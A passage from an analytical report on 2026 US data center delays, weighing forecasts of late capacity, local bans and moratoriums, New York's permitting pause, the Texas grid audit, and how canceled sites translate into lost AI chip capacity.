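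A vote in favor can be misleading too. In King George County, Virginia, Supervisor Cathy Binder voted for Amazon's deal only so that she could reopen it after new members joined the board, Data Center Dynamics reported. Under county rules, only members who had voted for a motion could bring it back.

Some places act before there is any developer to talk to. Johnson County, Iowa, adopted a one-year moratorium on data centers in 2025, although the industry had shown almost no interest in building there. Jon Green, a county supervisor, told Heatmap he didn't know whether a responsible data center was possible at a price companies would pay (*How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash*).

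Early talks can still save a company money when local officials oppose its project. Rizer had wanted to discuss the Ashburn campus with the university before it sold the land. If Amazon had learned of the county's position in time and taken an option on the land instead of buying it, it could have dropped the project at a cost of a few million dollars.

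## Was half of the capacity planned for 2026 late, and was opposition the cause?

Much of the capacity that developers announced for 2026 was never likely to open that year, and local opposition probably explains only a small part of the shortfall. The claim that half of American projects were late originated in the upper end of a global forecast.

### Where the figure came from

The forecast came from Sightline Climate, a market research firm that renamed itself Currence in June 2026. In February, *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) described the firm's database of 777 data centers above 50 MW, all announced since 2024 and totaling 190 GW. About 140 of them, with at least 16 GW, were due to open in 2026. Only about 5 GW of that was under construction, and the other 11 GW or so showed no visible progress, although a large data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build.

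Wang expected that 30% to 50% of the 16 GW would not be ready by the end of the year, based mainly on 2025, when 26% of expected capacity was late and developers quietly postponed another 10% of projects. Wang told Latitude Media (*Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*) that the 2026 projects would probably do worse, because companies had planned the 2025 projects before the current shortages of labor and equipment.

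Sightline forecast fewer delays than its construction figures suggest. If 30% to 50% of the capacity is late, 8 to 11 GW opens on time. Sightline could see work on only 5 GW, so another 3 to 6 GW would have to come within about ten months from sites where it saw none. Counting all those sites as late would have given an estimate of almost 70%. Sightline must have assumed that some of them would be built unusually fast or were further along than it could tell.

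All of these figures are global. Sightline Climate (2026) referred to "global data center capacity" in its press release, and Latitude Media reported that most of the 5 GW under construction was in the United States.

On April 1, Bloomberg published *America's AI Build-Out Hinges on Chinese Electrical Parts*, which used Sightline's data for the United States alone, where about 12 GW was due to open in 2026. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, 5 GW of that was under construction. But Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* and Wilkins's *Almost Half of US Data Centers That Were Supposed to Open* both give Bloomberg's figure as a third, which would be 4 GW. The lower figure fits better, since 5 GW was the worldwide total.

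Bloomberg blamed the delays on a shortage of electrical equipment. U.S. delivery of a high-power transformer took 24 to 30 months before 2020 and could take up to five years by 2026, Tom's Hardware reported. Electrical equipment makes up less than 10% of a data center's cost, but the building can't open without it. American buyers turned to China, importing more than 8,000 high-power transformers in the first ten months of 2025, up from fewer than 1,500 in all of 2022.

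Other outlets exaggerated the claim as they repeated it. Tom's Hardware wrote in its article that close to half of the year's American projects were "projected to be" delayed or canceled, but wrote in its headline that they already "have been." Wilkins wrote that the projects not yet under construction would probably be canceled. TechSpot described the worldwide totals of 16 GW and 140 projects as American. Martindale wrote that half of all planned US builds were running late and gave no source, but the figure probably comes from the same forecast, which covered only 2026. By October, KRDO's *Tech companies need more data centers* (2026) asked in its headline why nearly half of "all planned projects" were delayed or canceled. In February, Sightline had counted nine cancellations among its 777 projects.

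### SemiAnalysis's reply

In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argued that the claim uses the wrong total to calculate the share of capacity that is late. If the 12 GW includes projects that had no chance of opening in 2026, a large share of it will be late even if every serious project is on time.

Energy Abundance announced Data City, a 5 GW campus whose first 300 MW would open in 2026, but satellite images show no work at the site. In June 2025, APR Energy said the first phase of a 400 MW campus in Texas would open in early 2026, though it was still looking for a developer and a customer. Some public estimates count all 1.2 GW of Cloudburst's Texas campus as due in 2026, rather than just the first 50 MW.

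SemiAnalysis puts projects like these in 2028 or later. It generally considers a project past the riskiest stage once the developer has at least two of three things: land, a source of power and the necessary permits.

Knuhtsen and colleagues also say that Sightline badly undercounts construction. By their satellite count, the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction at sites they were building for themselves.

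Their last argument is that SemiAnalysis's own forecast for the end of 2026 had barely changed in six months. It had moved by about 1% for sites that hyperscalers build for themselves in North America, and by less than 5% for colocation, where customers lease space from a developer.

### How well the reply holds up

The two firms compete to sell project-by-project data to investors and energy companies, and each says others in the market rely too heavily on AI. Knuhtsen and colleagues blame the 50% figure on forecasts "vibe-coded" with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, but they don't show that Sightline made its list that way. Currence's founders wrote in CTVC's *The IPO boom is back, baby!* that they combine an AI system with human analysts.

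The argument about unrealistic projects is convincing, partly because Sightline's analysts agree with much of it. Wang told Latitude Media that delays were worst among smaller and newer companies. In June, before SemiAnalysis published its reply, Currence's founders estimated that roughly half of announced US capacity would never be built. Wood Mackenzie's *US data centre developers prioritise existing project pipelines* reports that 53% of American projects were past permitting, but that these made up only 32% of planned capacity. Larger projects therefore tend to be less advanced, so progress looks worse when measured in gigawatts than in number of projects.

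The criticism of Sightline's construction count is harder to judge. The 5 GW count covers only sites due to open in 2026. Wilkins reports that Sightline also found construction on 6.3 GW of the 21.5 GW due in 2027, and on 4.5 GW of a further 37 GW with no firm opening date. Adding the 4 GW for 2026 brings the American total to almost 15 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues don't say whether their figure for the two hyperscalers is limited to sites opening in 2026. If it isn't, they are comparing it with the wrong number. Their images may also be several months newer than Sightline's.

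Other counts suggest that Sightline did miss a lot. The investment bank Jefferies found 12 GW under construction in the United States in June out of 24 GW planned for the year, according to WireByte's *US Datacenter Capacity Delays Raise Concerns* (2026). The 12 GW is about three times Sightline's count from earlier in the year, and the difference seems too large for new construction alone to explain. But half of the planned capacity in Jefferies' count still wasn't under construction, a gap Jefferies attributed partly to double counting in the plans.

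| Count | Area | Due in 2026 | Under construction | Share under construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, February | World | 16 GW | 5 GW | 31% |
| Tom's Hardware and Wilkins, from Bloomberg, April | United States | 12 GW | 4 GW | 33% |
| WireByte, from Jefferies, June | United States | 24 GW | 12 GW | 50% |

*North America Data Center Trends H1 2026* (2026), from the property firm CBRE, puts the capacity under construction in the continent's eight main markets at 7.5 GW, up 24.8% in the first half of the year. This is only a partial check because it includes sites opening after 2026 and excludes construction outside those markets, but it shows that construction was speeding up.

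The stability of SemiAnalysis's forecast is weaker evidence than it seems, because a forecast can stay the same for six months and still be wrong. The public part of the article also gives the revisions only as percentages, and the firm sells the forecast itself. A forecast for the end of the year presumably includes data centers that opened in earlier years. If new sites make up a quarter of that total, a 1% change in the total is a 4% change in what opens during 2026, and a 5% change is 20%.

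SemiAnalysis says it warned clients about the late data center in Denton before CoreWeave reported the problem to investors. It also says it correctly predicted that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026. But in June that date was still six months away, so SemiAnalysis could only show that its forecast agreed with CoreWeave's own guidance.

Both firms' numbers could be right. If a developer promised to open a data center in 2026 and hasn't started building it, the project is late by the developer's own schedule, which is what Sightline measures. SemiAnalysis never expected the data center to open that year, so the delay doesn't change its forecast.

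Currence does not appear to have answered the criticism publicly or revised its estimate. On July 27, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported that a "recent" Currence outlook predicted delays for 30% to 50% of the year's capacity. This was almost certainly the February report under the company's new name, because all the main figures were the same, including the 777 projects and the 5 GW under construction, and so was some of the wording. An update would have been very useful, since a site with no construction by late July had almost no chance of opening that year.

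### What other counts show

Other groups estimated delays on a similar scale. In April, SynMax estimated that about 40% of American sites would miss their deadlines by more than three months, which the companies denied (Tom's Hardware, *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*). The same month, researchers at Oxford and the financial firm Marex estimated that 35% to 50% of planned AI data centers were behind schedule (Oxford Smith School, *35-50% planned AI data centres are behind schedule*).

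These estimates don't confirm Sightline's as strongly as their agreement suggests. SynMax compares construction with the dates that companies give investors or that its partner IIR Energy tracks, so its estimate also depends on how realistic those dates are. The same is probably true of the Oxford estimate, since delays are measured against a planned date.

Delays were also common before 2026. The *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026), by the property firm JLL, found that more than half of projects faced delays in 2025. JLL probably counted shorter delays than Sightline, which focused mainly on projects that missed the end of the year. Nearly 6 GW still came online in 2025, a record, according to Axios.

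If Sightline's forecast for 2026 is right, the 8 to 11 GW that opens on time would be a third to almost 90% more than what opened in 2025. The industry could therefore miss half of its announced target and still add a record amount of capacity. The comparison is rough because counts of past openings also differ. *AI Data Center Demand Outstrips Supply by 12 GW* (2026) reports Jefferies' figures for 2025, which are 8.9 GW of operational capacity and 21.1 GW of demand. If the 8.9 GW is what opened that year, it is about 50% more than Sightline's figure. Part of the difference may be that Sightline leaves out sites below 50 MW.

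By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a count of the capacity delivered that year. Wang told Axios in February that 2026 was on track to beat the record. SynMax found that by June some projects were running early, but companies had pushed about 4.5 GW back to late 2027. Once the year is over, readers should be able to check the largest AI sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, an open database last updated in late November.

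The same argument is likely to recur over the capacity planned for 2027. IIR Energy expected about 37 GW to open in the United States that year, but as of August 4 developers hadn't begun clearing land for about 20 GW of that, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying*. The median project takes about 18 months from land clearing to completion, so SynMax expected only a little over 20 GW to open.

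### Why the causes are hard to separate

None of these groups appears to have published a breakdown of the late capacity by cause. Satellite images can show that a site is empty, but not whether the developer is waiting for a transformer, a permit or a customer. Many companies, including Amazon, Meta and Vantage Data Centers, don't publish their schedules, Latitude Media reported, and a quarter of the projects due in 2026 hadn't disclosed how they would get their power.

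A single delay can also have several causes. In March 2025, the developer DataOne set out to build the first 50 MW of a 300 MW New Jersey campus for the cloud company Nebius in four months. It had never built a data center in the United States. Late deliveries from suppliers added two months. The outer structure went up quickly, but installing the power and cooling systems took much longer than planned, and SemiAnalysis estimates that the 50 MW wasn't finished until January or February 2026. One could also blame the original schedule, since even with the delay DataOne built faster than most of the industry does.

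One cause of delay can also lead to another. When a company turns to on-site power because it can't get a grid connection, a dispute over its air permit could appear in different lists as a power delay, a permitting delay or a case of local opposition. All three problems came up at Project Jupiter.

Shortages don't affect every company equally. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that hyperscalers order transformers and switchgear well before construction, buy some equipment from Chinese manufacturers and use prefabricated parts to save labor. A newer company may start looking for a transformer only after it has announced an opening date. Its data center then opens late because of a real shortage, but a better prepared company might have avoided the delay.

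### Which causes mattered most in 2026

Unrealistic schedules probably account for the largest part of the missing capacity. In February, about 11 of the 16 GW due that year had no visible construction, and at normal building speeds hardly any of it could have opened by December. Developers' inexperience explains only some of this. Latitude Media reported that QTS, a large, established developer, had announced nearly 5 GW since January 2024, and that about a quarter of it had missed its 2025 opening date and was still under construction.

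For projects that have funding and a customer, the biggest obstacle seems to be electricity. Business Report names access to power as the main constraint, with roughly 600 GW of proposed American projects yet to secure it. CBRE blamed power-related delays for a brief dip in construction at the end of 2025. The 600 GW includes many speculative projects, though. In Texas alone, the grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 GW from large power users in April, almost five times the state's record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 GW of data center demand in Texas to be "phantom."

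Equipment and labor come next. Bloomberg put equipment first, and its case is strong for transformers and switchgear. Some manufacturers have orders for the next three to four years, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, and Hitachi Energy's new transformer plant in Virginia won't open until 2028. But a shortage of equipment is easier to get around than a missing grid connection, because a company with enough money can order early or buy abroad. Jefferies listed labor, equipment and power together as bottlenecks but didn't say how much capacity each one held up.

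Permits and local opposition probably delayed the least capacity in 2026, although the evidence for ranking the causes of delay is thin. Sightline named opposition as one of three main causes, and Wang told Latitude Media that it was "now a true material driver of attrition." Latitude Media gave the example of a $1 billion project in Michigan that a local official had linked to Meta. Its developers withdrew their rezoning application in December 2025, after months of protest. A site that still needed rezoning then had almost no chance of opening in 2026, even without opposition.

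Most of the projects that opposition has stopped probably wouldn't have opened in 2026 anyway. Data centers take a median of 18 months from land clearing to completion, so one opening by December 2026 would typically have had to start by about June 2025. Of the 25 cancellations that Heatmap Pro attributed to opposition in 2025, 21 came after that. The other four, plus the six it counted in 2024, would come to about 1.9 GW if they were as large as the average project canceled in 2025. That is a high estimate of the 2026 capacity lost to cancellations caused by opposition, because it assumes that all ten projects had power and would have opened on time. Projects canceled that early should also have been off Sightline's list by February, so they can't explain why the projects still on it were late.

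Opposition could still have delayed projects that were not canceled, but clear cases are hard to find. Even at Project Jupiter, once due to open at the end of 2026, the lack of gas seems to have contributed more to the delay than opposition did.

CBRE gave local opposition much more weight in its August report. Data Center Frontier's *CBRE* quotes the report as calling opposition "a serious obstacle" and placing community engagement "on par with power procurement." CBRE was describing how developers choose new sites, so its view is compatible with a low ranking for 2026. A company choosing a site in August 2026 is unlikely to open a data center there before 2028, so most of the capacity that opposition stops now would have opened after 2026.

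## Which future capacity do the new bans and moratoriums put at risk?

The bans and moratoriums of 2026 mostly threaten data centers that would have opened in 2028 or later, since those still need permission from a town, a county or a state agency. The main exception is Texas, where in August 2026 the grid operator stopped letting large data centers connect, including some that were due to open within months.

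### How restrictions spread

A tracker of local moratoriums recorded 8 in May 2025 and 69 a year later. By August 2026, The Information had counted more than 500 towns and counties with bans or restrictions, and Heatmap Pro counted 530 that month. Most of the jump from 69 to more than 500 probably comes from a wider definition rather than from three months of new laws. The larger counts also include permanent bans and other rules, so a county that has never had a moratorium could be counted because it allows data centers only in industrial zones.

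All of these counts weight every place equally, so a rural county that no developer has ever approached adds as much to the total as Loudoun County, Virginia, would.

Many of the newer restrictions are in places where nobody had proposed a data center. Data Center Watch lists several from the summer of 2026. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused data center construction for 18 months. Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium through 2031 because officials worried about the local water supply. Superior, Wisconsin, paused data centers for a year after Google proposed a $2 billion project across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. In September, a Kentucky county became the first in its state to ban data centers permanently.

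Superior shows how a proposal in one town can close off land in the next. Developers who lose a site often look for another a few miles away, as Provident Realty Advisors did in Indiana. If neighboring communities have already adopted moratoriums, the developer has to look farther away, perhaps in a different utility's territory, where it would have to apply for power again.

State legislatures have also responded, but so far mostly with bills rather than laws. By April 2026, lawmakers in at least 12 states had filed moratorium bills, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Linklaters (2026) counts more than 300 bills, but that includes data center bills of every kind. Maine came closest to a statewide freeze in the spring, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the 20 MW bill, LD 307, in April.

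States and towns are stepping in because no federal framework governs the industry's growth, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. By early December 2026, Congress had neither paused construction nationally nor stopped states from pausing it themselves. The White House has pressed companies for voluntary promises on grid costs, but those don't change local zoning. Fortune (2026) describes the danger for the industry as an accumulation of local decisions "that federal policy cannot reach." Current policy doesn't reach them, but Congress could try to override them, as it has for interstate gas pipelines. A national pause, by contrast, would stop projects even in places that want them.

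### New York's pause on state permits

On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state with a statewide data center moratorium when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62. The moratorium covers building or expanding data centers that use, or could use, at least 50 MW.

The order works through environmental permits rather than zoning. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) explains that the state's Department of Environmental Conservation must stop processing discretionary approvals, which it has some freedom to refuse. These include certain air, water, wetlands and stormwater permits. Towns can still issue their own permits, and a project that needs only those may be able to proceed. Few AI campuses are likely to qualify, because sites that large usually have many diesel generators and disturb a lot of land.

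The pause is tied to the State Environmental Quality Review Act, which requires agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Hochul told the Department of Public Service to write a generic environmental impact statement, a single study of how data centers affect the state's power supply, water, air and neighborhoods, which agencies will use to judge individual projects. The order bars separate reviews of each data center until the statement is finished, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026).

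New York's order sets no length for its data center moratorium. Associated Press' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) said it would last "up to a year," and Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) called it a yearlong ban. Hochul has said the study would take about a year, but the order sets no deadline for it. The department must hold a technical conference on grid connections by the end of 2026 and publish proposals by February 12, 2027. Meeting those dates won't end the pause, so developers can't safely plan on it ending in July 2027.

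Data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt. So is any application that the environmental department had deemed complete before July 14. The second exemption protects the projects furthest along, but it could also exempt only one of two similar projects because its developer supplied a missing document a week earlier. Davis Wright Tremaine lists several questions a court might have to settle, including whether a governor can suspend permitting this way and whether developers who have already invested heavily have a right to continue.

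In June the legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, with a one-year moratorium on permits for sites above 20 MW. The bill would also create new electricity and water rates for data centers and require environmental assessments and labor protections, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*. A member of Hochul's administration called the bill complicated and said an order was the fastest way to act while talks continued, Foley & Lardner reported. The bill still had not reached Hochul by December 2, according to Dalban (2026) in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough*.

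The lower threshold would make little difference to AI, because the campuses hyperscalers want are usually far larger than 50 MW. It could cover a project that a developer has shrunk to 49 MW to avoid the order. The new rates may matter more in the long run, since they would still apply after the moratorium ended.

### The Texas audit

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told Texas's utility commission and grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data center seeking a grid connection before letting any more move forward. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) reports that he gave grid reliability as the purpose and complained that some data centers had not complied with a state survey of their water and power use. Projects that break the rules or don't cooperate "must be denied" a connection.

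ERCOT was already changing how it handled these requests. It had studied each project separately until more than 1,800 of them overwhelmed the queue. Its new process, Batch Zero, studies many projects of 75 MW or more together. Cobler (2026) reported in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* that the audit covers the 250 to 300 projects in that first batch. They total about 200 GW, more than twice the Texas grid's record demand.

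Most of the audit checks whether a project is real. Depending on the project's category, the developer has to show that it controls the land, has ordered equipment with long delivery times, has signed construction contracts and has a customer. ERCOT also planned to inspect some sites due to connect before April 2027. A separate review covers tax breaks, water, noise and who owns the project, much the same issues that residents complain about at local hearings.

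The pause on connections could delay many openings by itself, whereas the checks and paperwork would not. ERCOT (2026) told the commission on August 20 that it had stopped approving the final step, in which a site starts drawing power, for data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. Seventeen sites due to connect by the end of 2026 had finished every other step.

Those 17 sites would need 6.6 GW at full size, which they would reach over about five years. If their demand grew evenly, they would add roughly 1.3 GW in the first year. Another six sites with about 2 GW were expected to connect in the first quarter of 2027, and up to 17 more, with 6.9 GW, in the second quarter. ERCOT asked to keep these later sites in its grid stability studies while it verified them, because sites that missed a study would have lost their connection dates. The commission has allowed ERCOT to keep processing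 projects during the audit, according to Pillsbury (2026).

Utility Dive (2026) calls the directive a moratorium, but Gibson Dunn says it isn't one because it checks compliance with existing rules rather than stopping development. Developers can keep applying for permits and building, but the distinction makes little practical difference to a company that has finished a data center and lacks permission to switch it on.

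ERCOT said it would approve no large data centers until after the November elections, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. It planned to file its audit results by December 10, a week before the commission's December meeting. If approvals resumed right after that meeting, the pause would have lasted about four and a half months. At the earlier estimate of $18 million a week for each GW of finished but idle buildings, the pause would cost up to $350 million per GW. Most of the 17 sites should lose less, since not all were ready in August.

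Projects further back in the queue may wait longer. ERCOT was supposed to deliver the results of the Batch Zero study by April 9, 2027, but its general counsel, Chad Seely, told the commission that ERCOT would miss that deadline and gave no new date. A Jefferies analyst quoted by Utility Dive thought the 2027 legislative session could cause further delays.

Policy watchers interviewed in *Data center audit lacks specifics* (Cobler, 2026) questioned how much the audit would curb growth. They have a point, because ERCOT had already planned much of the checking and has only moved it forward. The audit could even help well-prepared companies, because removing projects that aren't ready would leave more power and ERCOT staff time for those that are. Requests to ERCOT had grown to about 474 GW by August, and many of them are probably speculative or duplicated. ERCOT had reviewed 290 technical models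 of how a data center would behave on the grid, and only about 18% were acceptable at first.

### What voters decided in November

On November 3, 2026, voters decided 41 local ballot measures involving data centers and sided against data centers in all but one. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects, including data centers (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). In September, Data Center Watch had counted only 17 measures for the 2026 election cycle, but it may have left out some local questions or measures that qualified late.

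The 41 votes were on very different measures, and 21 of them were in Ohio. There, Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers above 25 MW, while Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana banned them altogether. For AI, the two kinds of ban have almost the same effect, because a 25 MW limit allows a small local facility but not an AI campus.

Some of the seven measures in Illinois were only advisory, as was the one in New Jersey. Officials can ignore an advisory vote, though they may not want to do so shortly before their own election. Voters in Nevada refused to open the Eldorado Valley Transfer Area to data centers.

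A Wisconsin community instead now requires voters to approve any development that costs more than $450 million. Developers have announced costs of $7.5 billion to $12 billion per GW elsewhere, so a data center would pass that limit at about 40 to 60 MW. The measure doesn't ban anything, but it gives residents a vote on practically every hyperscale project, including ones the council supports.

Ballot measures can also be harder to undo than a council's moratorium. A new council can let a moratorium expire, but it usually needs another public vote to repeal a city charter amendment like the one in Trenton, Ohio.

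### Do restrictions fall where little is planned?

Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that moratoriums make alarming headlines but cover places that matter little for future capacity. Maine had less than 5 MW of planned data centers when its legislature voted to freeze them. Four Indiana counties (Fulton, Marshall, Putnam and White) had enacted moratoriums by April, and none had a data center or more than early-stage plans for one. Some towns on Data Center Watch's list also acted before anyone had applied to build a data center.

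This argument relies on planned capacity, which doesn't measure how useful land is as a fallback. A county with no proposals today may still have a good power line, which a developer may want after losing a site nearby. The argument also dates from June 2026, before the New York and Texas measures and the November votes, which are a fairer test of it than Maine.

New York's order affects far more capacity than Maine's bill would have, but probably closer to 1 GW than to the nearly 12 GW of data center requests that were waiting for grid connections in May. That queue was about 2,400 times what Maine had planned, and more than 8 GW of it had joined in 2025. Bisnow puts the state's data center pipeline at $10 billion and says much of it is at an early stage. At the usual announced cost per GW, $10 billion would pay for about 0.8 to 1.3 GW, so roughly nine-tenths of the queue either has no public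 price or isn't a serious project yet. New York has never been a leading market, partly because its commercial electricity is among the most expensive in North America.

Ohio has more than 200 operating data centers and ranks fifth among the states for projects, but its bans apply only within the communities that passed them, and most of the state remains open. A few bans in communities with large projects would matter more to AI companies than many bans in towns without projects. One such community is Trenton, where Prologis is suing to finish a 250 MW project.

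Texas fits the argument worst. It has more data center requests than almost anywhere, and Governor Abbott's pause reached sites that had completed every step except the last. Weak county zoning had made the state look safe to developers, but a single letter from Abbott held up more near-term capacity than hundreds of local moratoriums had. Cobler reported that Abbott acted amid a public backlash, although Abbott gave reliability as the reason in his letter.

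The evidence for Georgia is thinner. Knuhtsen and colleagues count the state's rejected rezonings among projects that existed mostly on paper, and the $30 million lawsuit over DeKalb County's moratorium doesn't show how much capacity the county lost. An article from November, discussed below, calls Georgia a high-risk state without giving reasons.

Most of the restrictions do seem to fall where little is planned, but the total capacity at risk depends heavily on a few state decisions, and Texas alone could outweigh the rest. SemiAnalysis was mainly defending its forecast for 2026, which the local measures barely affect. Even the Texas pause would lower that forecast by only part of the first year's 1.3 GW, because the sites had just a few months left to open in 2026.

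### Temporary pauses and permanent bans

A one-year moratorium can delay a data center by a full year, but it causes no delay if the site would have spent that year waiting for power anyway. Fortune reported that Morgan Stanley estimates grid connections in some regions already take five to seven years. A developer who can keep its place in that queue during a moratorium may open on the same date as before. The moratorium does more harm when the site has power available and lacks only a permit, or when the developer's land option runs out.

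Moratoriums also vary widely in length, and therefore in effect. Harpersville's lasts six months, while Independence County's runs for more than five years, which is longer than many data centers take to go from buying land to opening. For a company choosing sites in 2026, the Independence County moratorium is effectively a ban. Officials can also extend a short moratorium if they haven't finished writing the new rules.

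After a permanent ban, a developer knows it can't use the site, so it can give up its option on the land and spend its money in another county. Under a moratorium, it has to decide whether to keep paying for land it may never be allowed to use.

Projects that have already begun get very different treatment:

| Measure | Sites covered | Length | Projects already under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's order | 50 MW or more | Until the state finishes its study, perhaps a year | Exempt if the state application was complete before July 14, 2026, or if no discretionary state permit is needed |
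| New York's bill, not yet signed | Above 20 MW | One year | Freeze applies to new permits |
| Texas audit | 75 MW or more | Until ERCOT verifies the site | Not exempt unless already connected |
| Trenton, Ohio, charter amendment | Above 25 MW | Permanent | In court |

New York's exemption follows the usual pattern of giving projects more protection the further along they are. The Texas pause instead did the most harm to the companies whose data centers were closest to opening, which had also spent the most.

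### Why projects for 2028 and later are more exposed

In November 2026, EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* reported that projects planned for 2028 or later faced more regulatory risk than those planned for 2027, most of which were already progressing. It named Texas and Georgia as high-risk states and reported that local opposition had accompanied at least $260 billion in cancellations that year.

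The article doesn't give a source for these claims. The $260 billion almost certainly comes from Heatmap's October survey, which reached the same total, but the source of the comparison between 2027 and later years is unclear. Without the original analysis, readers can't check how regulatory risk was defined or how much greater it was thought to be.

The word "accompanied" also doesn't establish cause, and the article doesn't estimate how much computing capacity the cancellations removed. At the $12 billion per GW in Heatmap Pro's first-quarter data, $260 billion would be about 22 GW, spread over however many years the developers had planned to build. The $260 billion is about 9% of the $3 trillion in planned projects that Egan reported, though the two figures come from different trackers.

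The claim about timing is easier to believe because it follows from construction times. The median time from land clearing to completion is 18 months. At that pace, a data center due to open in December 2027 would have broken ground by June 2026, before Hochul's order and the November votes. It would normally have had its zoning and most of its permits by then.

If a project that lost a rezoning vote in December 2026 had instead won and started clearing land the next day, it would probably not have opened before the middle of 2028, and it would usually have needed more permits and a grid connection first. The whole process can take more than four years, so a developer just beginning to look for land at the end of 2026 might open in 2030 or 2031. Refusals at this stage remove capacity that nobody expected to use soon, so they can continue for years before the shortage of sites reduces the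 number of data centers opening.

Uptime Institute (2026) also found that the projects public protest had stopped or endangered in the first six weeks of the year were typically still at the land-buying or zoning stage. None had physical infrastructure. QTS, for example, canceled a planned data center in DeForest, Wisconsin.

The line between 2027 and 2028 capacity is less sharp than the EconoTimes article suggests. By early August, developers hadn't started clearing land for more than half of the 37 GW due in 2027. Most of those projects will open in 2028 at the earliest. Any that still need a rezoning or a state permit face the same risks as projects officially planned for 2028.

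EconoTimes mentions an estimate that 10 to 15 GW of 2027 capacity could be delayed, a little less than the shortfall SynMax's forecast implies. Neither figure shows how much is due to local opposition.

ERCOT's audit could also put some 2027 capacity in Texas at risk, even though construction is well advanced. The sites due to connect in the first half of that year would draw about 8.8 GW at full size. If ERCOT finished the audit in December and most of the sites passed, they could still open close to their planned dates. A longer audit would delay data centers that a forecaster looking only at satellite images would have considered safe.

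Developers who want to build in Texas after that depend more on the Batch Zero study, which had no new completion date when Seely spoke in August. They also have to separate real capacity from requests. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* notes that even the 41 GW for which the utility AEP has contracts may not connect when customers expect, because the timing depends on available resources. A contract is much better evidence of real capacity than a place in the queue, but a governor can still change the rules before a project opens.

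## How much does opposition slow the growth of compute for AI?

Local opposition has probably delayed the growth of AI compute by days or weeks so far, because the supply of compute is growing quickly and companies can replace many of the sites they lose. If developers would otherwise have built every project canceled amid local opposition in 2026, and nobody replaced any of them, the world would get its AI compute about two and a half months late. The delay could grow if towns and states keep refusing sites that already have power.

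### From megawatts to chips

Less than half of the power an AI data center draws reaches its AI chips. Epoch AI estimates the share from the design of the GB200, a recent Nvidia system. For every watt the chips use, the servers use 1.53 watts in total, because they also contain ordinary processors, memory and networking. The equipment that links the servers adds 14%, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses add another 40% at full load. The total is 2.44 watts (1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4), so about 41% of the power reaches the chips. Hyperscalers usually cool their buildings more efficiently, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes 20% rather than 40% for companies such as Google and Amazon, which raises the share to 48%.

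Nvidia rates its H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, at 700 watts. With the overheads, each one needs about 1.7 kilowatts, so 1 MW supports about 585 of them. Newer chips draw more power but do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s needed to perform as many 8-bit operations per second. The specifications in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) imply that each chip in a GB200 system equals about 2.5 H100s.

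*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, estimates that by December 2025 OpenAI was running 100,000 of those chips at a campus in Abilene, Texas, on a little more than 200 MW. That is about 2 kilowatts per chip, which seems to cover only the computing equipment. Adding 40% for cooling and losses gives 2.8 kilowatts, so 1 MW supports about 360 chips, which have the computing power of 900 H100s.

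Compute per megawatt should keep rising. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power in a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. If both trends are right, the largest sites get about 40% more compute from each megawatt every year. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects even faster gains at one site in Nebraska, from 840 H100-equivalents per MW of computing equipment in 2026 to almost 2,300 in the third quarter of 2028, as Google adds newer chips.

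Heatmap Pro counted 20 projects canceled in the first quarter of 2026, which together would have drawn 3.5 GW. The table converts that power into chips, assuming that all 20 would have been full-size AI data centers, with 40% added for cooling and losses.

| Equipment | H100-equivalents per MW | H100-equivalents in 3.5 GW |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 585 | 2.0 million |
| GB200 | 900 | 3.2 million |
| Mix projected for Google Omaha in 2028 | 1,600 | 5.7 million |

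The last row is probably closest to the compute lost, because few of these projects could have opened before 2028. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026. Even by the middle row's estimate, the canceled sites could have held almost five months of shipments at that rate.

JLL counted 66 GW of data centers under construction in North America in mid-2026 (Steele 2026, *Data center demand exceeds expectations*). The canceled 3.5 GW equals only about 5% of that.

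### What the growth figures measure

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Growth was faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

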